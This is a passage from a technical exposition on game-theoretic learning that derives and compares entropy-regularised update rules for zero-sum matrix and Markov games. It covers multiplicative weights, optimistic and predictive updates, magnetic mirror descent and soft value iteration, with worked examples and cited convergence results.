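The first term has a sharp peak at $p = 0.4$, with slope 3 on the left and −2 on the right. The entropy has slope $\log 1.5 \approx 0.405$ there, so it can't move the peak until $0.405\,\tau_\mu$ exceeds 2, at $\tau_\mu \approx 4.93$. Below that temperature, the maximiser's policy is exactly the Nash policy. The entropy term changes the minimiser's policy instead, so at $\tau_\mu = 1$ the minimiser plays its first action with probability 0.319 rather than 0.4. Finding a good policy for the minimiser takes a second run, with the entropy bonus given to the minimiser.

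Unlike the squared penalty, entropy can't reproduce a Nash policy that leaves some actions out, because it gives every action positive probability. For both penalties, the safe range of strengths depends on the game. Abe and colleagues describe a family of three-action games in which this range shrinks towards zero, and in one of them the strength has to stay below about 0.06. They prove their theorems for matrix games and for sequential games that can be written in a similar bilinear form. They suggest that the idea may extend to zero-sum Markov games, but do not prove it.

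## Choosing an update rule that converges in a single-state game

Repeatedly substituting one logit equation into the other can move the policies away from the QRE, even in a two-by-two game. Rules that converge change each policy a little at a time. They differ mainly in whether a player responds to the opponent's current policy or to a prediction of the next one.

### Adding entropy to multiplicative weights

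In a matrix game with payoff table $A$, the slope of the maximiser's regularised objective in the direction of action $a$ is $[A\nu_t]_a - \tau\log\mu_t(a)$, apart from a constant that is the same for every action. Mirror ascent follows this slope while penalising movement away from the current policy:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \arg\max_\mu \sum_a \mu(a)\big([A\nu_t]_a - \tau\log\mu_t(a)\big) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \mu_t).$$

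At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\mu(a)$ is the same, which gives $\log\mu_{t+1}(a) = (1-\eta\tau)\log\mu_t(a) + \eta[A\nu_t]_a$ plus a constant. The minimiser's rule follows in the same way:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a) \propto \mu_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta[A\nu_t]_a}, \qquad \nu_{t+1}(b) \propto \nu_t(b)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{-\eta[A^\top\mu_t]_b}.$$

This is the regularised multiplicative update, which reduces to ordinary multiplicative weights at $\tau = 0$. At $\tau > 0$, any pair of policies that the update leaves unchanged must satisfy the logit equations, so the QRE is the only fixed point for any step size. At $\eta = 1/\tau$ the exponent is zero and each player moves directly to the logit response, so the update becomes the substitution procedure and fails in the same ways.

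The exponent $1-\eta\tau$ makes old payoffs fade. Applying the update $t$ times gives

$$\log\mu_t(a) = (1-\eta\tau)^t\log\mu_0(a) + \eta\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\eta\tau)^{t-1-k}[A\nu_k]_a + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplicative weights weights payoffs from all steps equally. With entropy regularisation and $\eta = \tau = 0.1$, a payoff loses 1% of its weight per step and half after 69 steps. The weights add up to $1/\tau$ in the long run, so the player gives a logit response to an average of past payoffs in which recent ones count most.

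In *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013) proved that, in continuous time, players who discount old payoffs exponentially and choose by a smooth best response follow the same path as players whose dynamics include a penalty that keeps them off the boundary of the strategy space. Their convergence theorems cover potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gains from switching, so they don't establish whether play converges in zero-sum games.

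Economists had also reached this rule by modelling players who gradually forget past payoffs. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated players who multiply each action's running score by $1-\alpha$, add the latest payoff, and choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$. Setting $\beta = \eta$ and $\alpha = \eta\tau$ gives exactly the regularised multiplicative update. In random games with 50 moves per player, play usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. It became chaotic when memory was long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated. In the limit of small steps, stability for a given degree of conflict depended only on the temperature $\tau = \alpha/\beta$.

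### How much forgetting matching pennies needs

Let $u$ be the maximiser's log-odds of playing heads, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and let $v$ be the minimiser's. Both are zero at equilibrium. If the minimiser plays heads with probability $q$, heads pays the maximiser $2(2q-1)$ more than tails, and close to equilibrium $2q-1 \approx v/2$. The update therefore becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_{t+1} \\ v_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1-\eta\tau & \eta \\ -\eta & 1-\eta\tau \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u_t \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

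This matrix turns the point $(u,v)$ around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2}.$$

The $\eta^2$ comes from the players chasing each other, and it pushes play outwards. Forgetting pulls play inwards, by an amount roughly proportional to $\eta\tau$. The pull wins when the factor is below 1, which requires

$$\eta < \frac{2\tau}{1+\tau^2}.$$

At $\tau = 0$ no positive step size qualifies. With $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is 1.00499, so the distance grows by about half a per cent per step and doubles in about 139 steps. Bailey and Piliouras proved that multiplicative weights drifts outward like this in general. At $\tau = 0.1$ the factor is 0.99504, and the distance halves in about 139 steps. One turn around the equilibrium takes 62 or 63 steps in both cases.

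The effect also appears away from equilibrium. From the earlier 70/50 starting position, an unregularised step with $\eta = 0.1$ raised the summed KL divergence, but the same step with $\tau = 0.1$ lowers it from 0.0872 to 0.0863.

Doubling the step size to 0.2 at $\tau = 0.1$ exceeds the limit of 0.198 and breaks the condition. Play then cycles without converging, but it stays away from the boundary because the two actions' payoffs differ by at most 2 and the fading weights keep the log-odds within $\pm 2/\tau$.

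Convergence is fastest at $\eta = \tau/(1+\tau^2)$, half the limit, where each step multiplies the distance by $1/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. For small $\tau$, the distance shrinks by a fraction of about $\tau^2/2$ per step. Dividing the temperature by ten therefore makes convergence about a hundred times slower, even with the best step size.

### Responding to the opponent's next policy

The outward push arises because each player responds to a policy that the opponent is about to abandon. Cen and colleagues start from an idealised rule without this delay, the implicit update:

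$$\mu_{t+1}(a) \propto \mu_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}e^{\eta[A\nu_{t+1}]_a}, \qquad \nu_{t+1}(b) \propto \nu_t(b)^{1-\eta\tau}e^{-\eta[A^\top\mu_{t+1}]_b}.$$

Write $\zeta$ for the pair $(\mu,\nu)$, $\zeta_\tau$ for the QRE, and let KL between pairs be the sum over the two players. For any $\eta$ up to $1/\tau$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_\tau \,\|\, \zeta_t) \le (1-\eta\tau)^t\,\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_\tau \,\|\, \zeta_0).$$

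The proof is short. Take logarithms of the maximiser's update and subtract the logit equation for the QRE, multiplied by $\eta\tau$. What remains on the payoff side is $\eta A(\nu_{t+1}-\nu_\tau)$, plus a constant. Now multiply by $\mu_{t+1}-\mu_\tau$ and sum over actions, do the same for the minimiser, and add the two results. The payoff terms are $\eta(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_\tau)^\top A(\nu_{t+1}-\nu_\tau)$ with opposite signs, so they cancel. The logarithms rearrange into

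$$\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_\tau \| \zeta_{t+1}) = (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_\tau \| \zeta_t) - (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_{t+1} \| \zeta_t) - \eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_{t+1} \| \zeta_\tau).$$

The last two terms can only strengthen the bound, so dropping them gives the contraction. The ordinary update uses $\nu_t$ in place of $\nu_{t+1}$, so the payoff terms no longer cancel and leave a remainder that depends on how far the opponent moved during the step.

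Players cannot run the implicit update as written, because each needs the other's next policy before choosing its own. At $\eta = 1/\tau$ the update reaches the QRE in one step, but only because computing that step means solving the logit equations.

### Predicting the next policy

Cen and colleagues replace the unknown next policy with a prediction. Each player keeps a main policy $\mu_t$ and a predicted policy $\bar\mu_t$, and every iteration has two parts:

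$$\bar\mu_{t+1}(a) \propto \mu_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}e^{\eta[Az_t]_a}, \qquad \mu_{t+1}(a) \propto \mu_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}e^{\eta[A\bar\nu_{t+1}]_a}.$$

The minimiser does the same with the sign of the payoffs reversed. The predictive update sets $z_t = \nu_t$, the opponent's current main policy, and so needs two payoff evaluations per iteration, one against $\nu_t$ and one against $\bar\nu_{t+1}$. The optimistic update sets $z_t = \bar\nu_t$, the opponent's previous prediction. It needs only one new evaluation per iteration, because the player already has the payoffs against $\bar\nu_t$ from the iteration before. In both versions the players can work separately, because each needs the expected payoffs of its own actions but not the payoff table or the opponent's policy.

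Let $L$ be the largest absolute entry of the payoff table. Cen and colleagues prove that both rules match the contraction of the implicit update,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_\tau \,\|\, \zeta_t) \le (1-\eta\tau)^t\,\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_\tau \,\|\, \zeta_0),$$

provided that

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{\tau+2L} \;\text{ (predictive)}, \qquad \eta \le \min\Big\{\frac{1}{2\tau+2L},\, \frac{1}{4L}\Big\} \;\text{ (optimistic)}.$$

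These limits barely change as $\tau$ goes to zero, whereas the limit for the ordinary update shrinks in proportion to $\tau$. In matching pennies with $\eta = \tau = 0.1$, the predictive update brings play 1.5% closer to equilibrium per step, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary one.

The iteration count grows very slowly with the number of actions, because it depends on the initial KL divergence only through its logarithm, and that divergence is at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|+\log|\mathcal{B}|$ when both policies start uniform. The theorem also bounds the error in the logarithm of each action's probability, so even rare actions approach their QRE probabilities at a linear rate.

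To test the rules, Cen and colleagues generated games with 100 actions per player and payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the errors fell linearly, and the curves for the two rules overlapped. Higher temperatures produced smaller errors after 1,000 iterations. These results agree with the theorem, although random payoff tables are not a demanding test of a worst-case guarantee. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees only that 1,000 iterations reduce the KL divergence to at most 37% of its starting value.

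A small enough temperature also yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. To reach exploitability $\epsilon$, Cen and colleagues set $\tau = \epsilon/\big(4(\log|\mathcal{A}|+\log|\mathcal{B}|)\big)$ and need a number of iterations proportional to $L/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. In a game with 100 actions per player, payoffs between −1 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the temperature is about 0.0027, and their bounds guarantee this exploitability after about 17,400 optimistic iterations. Only the regularised game must have a unique equilibrium, so the original game may have many Nash equilibria.

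These results assume that both players follow the rule. If the opponent holds a fixed policy, the learner converges to its regularised best response by the same contraction. If the opponent behaves arbitrarily, Cen and colleagues prove that the optimistic update with step sizes $\eta_t = 1/((t+1)\tau)$ has regret of order at most $\log T$ in the regularised game after $T$ rounds. Setting $\tau$ proportional to $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ gives regret of order at most $\sqrt{T\log T}$ in the original game.

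The regret guarantee and the linear rate use different step sizes, so they don't apply to the same run. Under the decreasing schedule, the exponent is $1-\eta_t\tau = t/(t+1)$, which gives every past payoff equal weight. This suits a learner who has to do well against the opponent's whole history, but older payoffs no longer lose weight relative to newer ones, as they do with a constant step size.

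### Magnetic mirror descent

A simpler alternative is to keep the ordinary update and take smaller steps. Sokota and colleagues analyse a general version called magnetic mirror descent. Let $x_t(a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. The next policy maximises expected payoff minus two penalties, one for distance from a reference policy $\rho$ (the magnet) and one for distance from the current policy:

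$$\mu_{t+1} = \arg\max_\mu \sum_a \mu(a)x_t(a) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \mu_t).$$

The solution has the closed form

$$\mu_{t+1}(a) \propto \big[\mu_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\eta\tau}e^{\eta x_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

With a uniform reference, magnetic mirror descent is the regularised multiplicative update with a different step size. Setting $\eta' = \eta/(1+\eta\tau)$ gives $1-\eta'\tau = 1/(1+\eta\tau)$, so the formula becomes $\mu_{t+1}(a) \propto \mu_t(a)^{1-\eta'\tau}e^{\eta' x_t(a)}$. The two rules differ only in that mirror ascent uses the entropy penalty's slope at the old policy, while magnetic mirror descent uses the full penalty at the new one. The change of step size compensates for this difference.

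Sokota and colleagues prove that if $\eta \le \tau/L^2$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_\tau \,\|\, \zeta_{t}) \le \Big(\frac{1}{1+\eta\tau}\Big)^{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(\zeta_\tau \,\|\, \zeta_0).$$

Matching pennies shows that the bound can't be improved in general. There $L = 1$, and the largest permitted step, $\eta = \tau$, corresponds to $\eta' = \tau/(1+\tau^2)$, the step size that converges fastest in the spiral calculation. The bound guarantees a factor of $1/(1+\tau^2)$ for the KL divergence. The spiral calculation gives $1/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$ for the distance, and since KL divergence is proportional to squared distance near equilibrium, the two factors agree exactly.

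Besides entropy, the theorem allows regularisation towards any reference policy that gives every action positive probability, and it allows other ways of measuring distance. It also covers sequential games with hidden information if the players represent their policies by the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. The rule then converges to the normal-form QRE. Sokota and colleagues describe this as the first linear convergence result for such games by a method that uses only payoffs, not second derivatives.

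Sokota and colleagues tested the matrix-game version on payoff tables from a two-player variant of the board game Diplomacy, with up to 50 actions per player. Magnetic mirror descent, the predictive update and the optimistic update all converged linearly to the QRE at the largest step sizes that theory allows. The sequential version also converged linearly to the QRE in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and in a small version of the board game Hex with hidden moves. In Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, which have more than 8,000 positions each, the exact QRE was difficult to compute with their solver. They therefore measured how much the players could gain by deviating in the regularised game, and this gain also shrank linearly.

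Changing the reference during training can reduce the bias of the QRE, but according to *NashDreamer* (2026), magnetic mirror descent has no known convergence results with a changing reference. Magnetic mirror descent is also easy to use with neural networks, because each iteration is a single ordinary policy update with an extra penalty.

### How many iterations each rule needs

Suppose that $L = 1$ and we want to cut the KL divergence from the QRE by a factor of a million. If each iteration multiplies the divergence by at most $c$, this takes at most $\log(10^6)/\log(1/c)$ iterations. The table below gives this bound at three temperatures, with the largest step size that each theorem allows.

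| Rule | Payoff evaluations per iteration | $\tau = 0.01$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 1 | 138,000 | 1,390 | 20 |
| Optimistic update | 1 | 5,500 | 546 | 48 |
| Predictive update | 2 | 2,770 | 283 | 34 |

At $\tau = 0.01$, the optimistic update can use a step size of 0.25, while magnetic mirror descent can use only 0.01, which accounts for the 25-fold gap. The predictive update takes half as many iterations as the optimistic one but needs about as many payoff evaluations.

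The optimistic update's prediction step improves the guarantee only when the temperature $\tau$ is below $(2-\sqrt{3})L$, or about $0.27L$. Above that, magnetic mirror descent, the simpler rule, has the better guarantee, so training runs that start at a high temperature can use it with little loss. The optimistic update is the better choice for closely approximating a Nash equilibrium, because $\tau$ has to shrink along with the target exploitability $\epsilon$. It then needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ iterations, while magnetic mirror descent needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms.

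These are worst-case figures. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the linearised optimistic update with $\eta = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.01$ takes only about 185 iterations to achieve the same reduction, compared with 5,500 in the worst case. Magnetic mirror descent still takes the full 138,000 there.

### Optimism without regularisation

Without the entropy term ($\tau = 0$), the same optimistic update takes about 200 iterations to converge in matching pennies, only slightly more than with it. Prediction alone is enough to make the iterates spiral inwards instead of outwards in this game, which raises the question of whether regularisation is necessary.

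Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights approaches the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game when the equilibrium is unique. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proves convergence without assuming uniqueness, for a class of problems that includes all matrix games, with a constant step size below $1/(3L)$. The difficult part was ruling out play that slows down near the boundary and stops short of an equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

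It can take arbitrarily long. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, constructed a two-by-two game for each small $\delta > 0$ in which the exploitability is still above a fixed constant after about $1/\delta$ rounds. The row player pays the column player the amount in the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12+\delta & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

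When $\delta = 0.01$, the row player chooses the first row 99.0% of the time at equilibrium, and the column player chooses the first column 49.5% of the time.

Starting from uniform policies, play goes wrong in three stages. The column player moves towards column 2, which does well against row 2, and the row player responds by almost abandoning row 2. Against row 1, column 1 is better for the column player by only $\delta$ per round, so the drift back to column 1 takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds. Throughout those rounds, row 1 has the lower loss for the row player, whose running total in favour of row 1 keeps growing.

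Eventually the column player passes the equilibrium, and row 2 becomes the better reply. But the row player's choice depends on the total, which takes on the order of another $1/\delta$ rounds to run down. Meanwhile the column player moves far past the equilibrium. The cycle then repeats, shrinking slowly. In the simulation with $\delta = 0.01$, the probability of row 2 fell as low as $e^{-50}$, and Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision.

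They conclude that no bound depending only on the size of the payoff table and the number of rounds can guarantee convergence for optimistic multiplicative weights. The same holds for several other rules that respond to accumulated payoffs, including one that uses a quadratic penalty instead of the entropy penalty. They expect that decreasing step sizes would not help, and their runs with an adaptive step size showed the same cycling.

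Optimistic gradient descent ascent avoids this problem. Its exploitability falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every game, with a constant that depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. When a gradient step would push a probability above 1, the rule sets it to 1 and discards the excess. Because the excess doesn't accumulate over successive steps, the player can reverse direction as soon as the payoffs do.

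Entropy regularisation is another way to discount old payoffs. In the game above, choosing row 1 lowers the row player's loss by at most ½ per round, so under the regularised update its log-odds in favour of row 1 stay below $1/(2\tau)$, however long the column player takes to return. The old payoffs lose most of their weight within a few multiples of $1/(\eta\tau)$ steps, and the guaranteed rate does not depend on $\delta$. The drawback is that the players approach a QRE, so the temperature must be low enough to keep the bias acceptable.

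*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains the slowness geometrically for games with a single equilibrium that uses every action. In these games, the KL divergence shrinks linearly, but the number of steps needed can grow exponentially in $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. A matching lower bound shows that a better analysis cannot remove this dependence. Each step makes little progress near the boundary because a change in accumulated payoffs hardly alters the policy there. In one pair of two-by-two games, run for 1,500 iterations with $\eta = 0.2$, play converged much more slowly when the equilibrium probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 than when they were all 0.5.

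This makes regularisation most useful in games where good play uses some action only rarely, such as an occasional bluff. It is less useful when the equilibrium is well mixed, as in matching pennies.

### Faster methods without entropy

Some update rules converge without regularisation. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) studies an unregularised multiplicative rule that makes its prediction with a very large step, close to a full best response, and its update with a small one. The rule's exploitability shrinks geometrically in games with a unique equilibrium, at a rate that depends on the game. In the paper's experiments, it matched or beat optimistic gradient descent ascent, and the influence of earlier rounds appears to fade quickly. But it is not a no-regret rule, so it lacks the optimistic update's protection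 against arbitrary opponents. The paper lists as an open problem whether any rule can converge geometrically at a rate that depends only on the number of actions.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest competing guarantee. Its method turns the average of one learning process into the last iterate of another. Each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights in the background and plays the running average of the resulting background policies. Payoffs in a matrix game are linear in the opponent's policy, so a player can calculate the payoffs against the opponent's latest background policy from those against two successive averages. The background process then continues as if both players had played their background policies. With $d$ actions per player, exploitability after $T$ rounds is of order $\log d/T$.

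This is slightly better than the regularised method, which reaches order $\log T/T$, and it has no temperature to choose. Cai and colleagues also object that regularisation gives a weaker kind of guarantee, because the trainer has to fix $\tau$ according to the planned number of iterations and the bound on exploitability holds only at the end. A learner could meet such a guarantee trivially by running any no-regret rule and playing its average strategy in the last round. Lowering $\tau$ gradually gives a guarantee at every round, but the known rate is only about $T^{-1/4}$. The objection applies to finding a Nash equilibrium; if the goal is the QRE at a chosen temperature, the bound of Cen, Wei and Chi holds at every iteration.

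The averaging method is therefore hard to beat for approximating a Nash equilibrium in a matrix game small enough to store as a table. However, it relies on payoffs being linear in each player's policy, which is not true of state-by-state policies in a Markov game, and on averaging policies, which is awkward with neural networks.

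## Computing soft minimax values when the game is known

The update rules above solve a matrix game with a fixed payoff table. In a game with several states, the table for one state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. Shapley's method can compute these values when the transition probabilities are known. It starts from a guess at the values, solves a matrix game in every state, and repeats with the new values. Entropy regularisation changes the method only by adding entropy terms to each state's matrix game.

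Write the soft value of a payoff table $M$ as

$$\mathrm{val}_\tau(M) = \max_\mu\min_\nu\; \mu^\top M\nu + \tau\mathcal{H}(\mu) - \tau\mathcal{H}(\nu).$$

The soft Bellman operator takes a guess $Q$ at the soft action values in every state and returns a new one:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\tau Q)(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,\mathrm{val}_\tau\big(Q(s')\big).$$

Applying it over and over is soft value iteration.

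Cen and colleagues print the entropy terms of the per-state game with reversed signs, which penalises each player for its own randomness and leaves the game without an equilibrium. For example, with the payoff table $(2,-1;\,-1,1)$ at $\tau = 1$, whoever commits first does best to play the first action with probability 0.4 and take an entropy penalty of 0.673, while the other player replies with a single action and takes no penalty. The max-min is then $0.2 - 0.673 = -0.473$ and the min-max is $0.873$, so a program that copies the formula gets an answer that depends on the order of optimisation. With the correct signs, both values are 0.220.

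### Why the passes converge

Suppose two guesses $Q$ and $Q'$ differ by at most $\delta$ in every entry. For any pair of policies, $\mu^\top Q(s)\nu$ and $\mu^\top Q'(s)\nu$ are weighted averages of those entries, so they also differ by at most $\delta$. The entropy terms depend only on the policies and are the same for both. The soft values of the two tables therefore differ by at most $\delta$. The operator then averages over next states, which can't increase the difference, and multiplies by $\gamma$:

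$$\|\mathcal{T}_\tau Q - \mathcal{T}_\tau Q'\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|Q - Q'\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks all distances by a constant factor has exactly one fixed point, $Q_\tau^\star$, and repeated passes approach it from any starting guess. The error after $t$ passes is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error.

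This rate doesn't depend on the temperature. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error bound halves every 69 passes, with or without entropy. The entropy term does affect how much computation it takes to solve the matrix games within each pass.

We still need to check that the fixed point gives the value of the whole game. Let $V(s) = \mathrm{val}_\tau(Q_\tau^\star(s))$, and let the maximiser play the QRE policy of each state's table. Whatever the minimiser does in the current step, the maximiser expects at least $V(s)$, provided that reaching state $s'$ is worth $V(s')$. Repeating the argument in $s'$ and in every later state moves this assumption further into the future, where discounting makes its effect as small as we like. The maximiser's policy therefore guarantees at least $V(s)$ over the whole game. By the same reasoning, the minimiser can hold the maximiser to at most $V(s)$, so $V$ is the soft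 minimax value $V_\tau^\star$. The lack of concavity noted earlier is not a problem here, because the argument uses only the concave-convex structure of one state at a time.

### Why simultaneous moves need a solver

A single agent doesn't need a solver. As shown earlier, its best regularised policy is worth $\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, the log-sum-exp of the action values, which is a smooth version of their maximum. With two players moving at once, this formula eliminates only the maximiser and leaves

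$$\mathrm{val}_\tau(M) = \min_\nu\Big\{\tau\log\sum_a e^{[M\nu]_a/\tau} - \tau\mathcal{H}(\nu)\Big\}.$$

Here $\nu$ appears inside the exponentials, so the formula can't be applied a second time. The expression in braces is strongly convex, which makes the minimum easy to find numerically. A one-dimensional search finds it when there are two actions, and the predictive and optimistic updates find it for larger tables.

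A second log-sum-exp would be correct if the minimiser saw the maximiser's action before replying. The minimiser could then respond to each row $a$ separately, making that row worth $-\tau\log\sum_b e^{-M_{ab}/\tau}$, and the maximiser would take the log-sum-exp of these numbers. For the lopsided table, the three ways of ordering the moves give quite different values:

| Who sees the other's move | Soft value at $\tau = 1$ | Limit as $\tau \to 0$ |
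|---|---|---|
| Minimiser | −0.394 | −1 |
| Nobody | 0.220 | 0.2 |
| Maximiser | 0.792 | 1 |

In a turn-based game, the closed form is exact. The maximiser's states use the log-sum-exp above and the minimiser's states use $-\tau\log\sum_b e^{-Q(s,b)/\tau}$, so a pass takes about as much computation as it would for a single agent.

### A game that can repeat

Now let the lopsided table be the only state of a Markov game. If both players choose their first action, the maximiser receives 2 and they play again, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Any other pair of actions ends the game. If $V$ is the current guess at the value, the table to solve is

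$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 + 0.5V & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As before, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the maximiser and the minimiser play their first action. The first row now pays $(5 + 0.5V)q - 2$ more than the second, so at $\tau = 1$ the logit equations are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-((5+0.5V)q-2)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{(5+0.5V)p-2}}.$$

Each pass solves these by bisection and puts the resulting soft value back into the table. Starting from $V = 0$:

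| Pass | $p$ | $q$ | New value | Error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.2197 | 0.0228 | 0.1212 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 0.381 | 0.2404 | 0.0021 | 0.0606 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 0.380 | 0.2423 | 0.0002 | 0.0303 |

The values approach 0.2425. The theorem guarantees only that each pass at least halves the error, but here each pass shrinks it about elevenfold. A small change in $V$ affects the result only if play continues, which has probability $pq \approx 0.185$ at the equilibrium, so each pass multiplies the error by about $0.5 \times 0.185 = 0.092$. This multiplier reaches its worst case, $\gamma$, only if the game never ends.

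Without entropy, the value of this game solves $V = (1 + 0.5V)/(5 + 0.5V)$, which gives 0.217. The soft value at $\tau = 1$ is only 0.025 higher, because the two players' entropies nearly cancel. The chance of another round makes the first column worse for the minimiser, who plays it 38.0% of the time instead of 39.1%.

### Solving each state only approximately

The method of Cen and colleagues for Markov games has two loops. The outer loop starts from $Q = 0$. In each pass, the inner loop starts from uniform policies and runs the predictive or optimistic update for a fixed number of iterations in every state. The regularised payoff of the last pair of policies in each state becomes that state's new value, and the outer loop recomputes $Q$ from these values, the rewards and the transition probabilities.

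The inner loop never solves a table exactly, but its errors do less damage than one might expect. For any pair of policies in a matrix game with payoff table $M$, the regularised payoff differs from the soft value by exactly

$$(\mu-\mu_\tau)^\top M(\nu-\nu_\tau) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \nu_\tau) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \mu_\tau).$$

Every term is second order in the distance from equilibrium. In the first pass of the example above, raising both $p$ and $q$ by 0.01 changes the value by only about 0.0005.

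These small errors do accumulate over the outer passes. If every inner solution is within $\delta$ of the true soft value of its table, the errors $e_t$ in the action values satisfy

$$e_{t+1} \le \gamma(e_t + \delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t \le \gamma^t e_0 + \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the final error can be 99 times the inner error. Cen and colleagues therefore solve each table to within $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ to get a final error of order $\epsilon$.

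Long games also force smaller inner steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the action values can be as large as $(1+\tau\log|\mathcal{A}|)/(1-\gamma)$, and the largest safe step size is inversely proportional to the size of the table's entries. The outer loop needs on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ passes and the inner loop on the order of $1/(\tau(1-\gamma))$ iterations per pass. Up to logarithmic factors, the total is

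$$\frac{1}{\tau(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To approximate a Nash equilibrium of the original game to within $\epsilon$, Cen and colleagues set $\tau$ proportional to $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/\log|\mathcal{A}|$, which raises the total to about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon)$.

These iteration counts do not depend on the number of states. The bounds for several earlier policy-based methods include a concentrability coefficient, which measures how unevenly play can visit the states and may grow with the size of the game. The new method avoids that factor because it updates every state in every iteration, including states that play would rarely reach. Its running time therefore still depends on the number of states.

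The constants are large as well. With 20 actions per player, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.1$, action values can be as large as 130. For accuracy to within 0.2, using the predictive update and the largest step size in the theorem, the bounds require about 714 outer passes of 40,000 inner iterations each, or roughly 29 million iterations in every state.

The experiment that accompanies the theorem showed convergence with much less computation than the theorem requires. Cen and colleagues generated a random game with 100 states, 20 actions per player and $\gamma = 0.99$, in which each pair of actions could lead to any of ten next states. One set of runs used a step size of 0.005 and 400 inner iterations per pass, and another varied the number of inner iterations, with 2,000 outer passes. The largest error in the action values fell faster at higher temperatures, and the two inner rules gave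 overlapping curves.

At $\tau = 0.1$, the theory guarantees only an 18% reduction in the KL divergence from the QRE after 400 inner iterations with that step size, so the guarantee is very loose for games like this one. If the inner loop were solved exactly, 2,000 outer passes would shrink the initial error by a factor of about 500 million. Any visible error left must therefore come from the inner loop, and more outer passes would not remove it.

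Accurate values do not automatically give accurate policies. If the entries of a table are at most $L$ in size and contain errors of up to $\delta$, Cen and colleagues show that the logarithm of each QRE probability can be off by at most

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\Big(\frac{2L}{\tau}+1\Big)\delta.$$

With $L = 1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this is about 40,000 times $\delta$. The inner loop converges linearly, so the extra precision increases the number of iterations by only a logarithmic factor. If the values came from noisy samples, each extra digit would need about a hundred times as much data.

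The nested method also wastes computation, since it discards the policies after each pass and starts again from uniform ones, even late in the run when the tables hardly change. Single-loop methods keep the policies and update them together with the values.

### Planning from one state

Sweeping over every state is impossible when a game has a vast or continuous state space. A player choosing only the next move can instead estimate the current state's value with a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a random reward and next state. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) showed that, in theory, entropy regularisation greatly reduces the number of simulator calls this planning needs. The result covers single agents and turn-based games, where the value has a closed form.

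The starting point is sparse sampling, which Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng proposed in 1999. To estimate a state's value to within $\epsilon$, it draws on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ next states for every action and estimates their values in the same way, with slightly less precision. The recursion continues to a depth of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The method therefore makes about $(1/\epsilon)^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ simulator calls, which grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\epsilon$.

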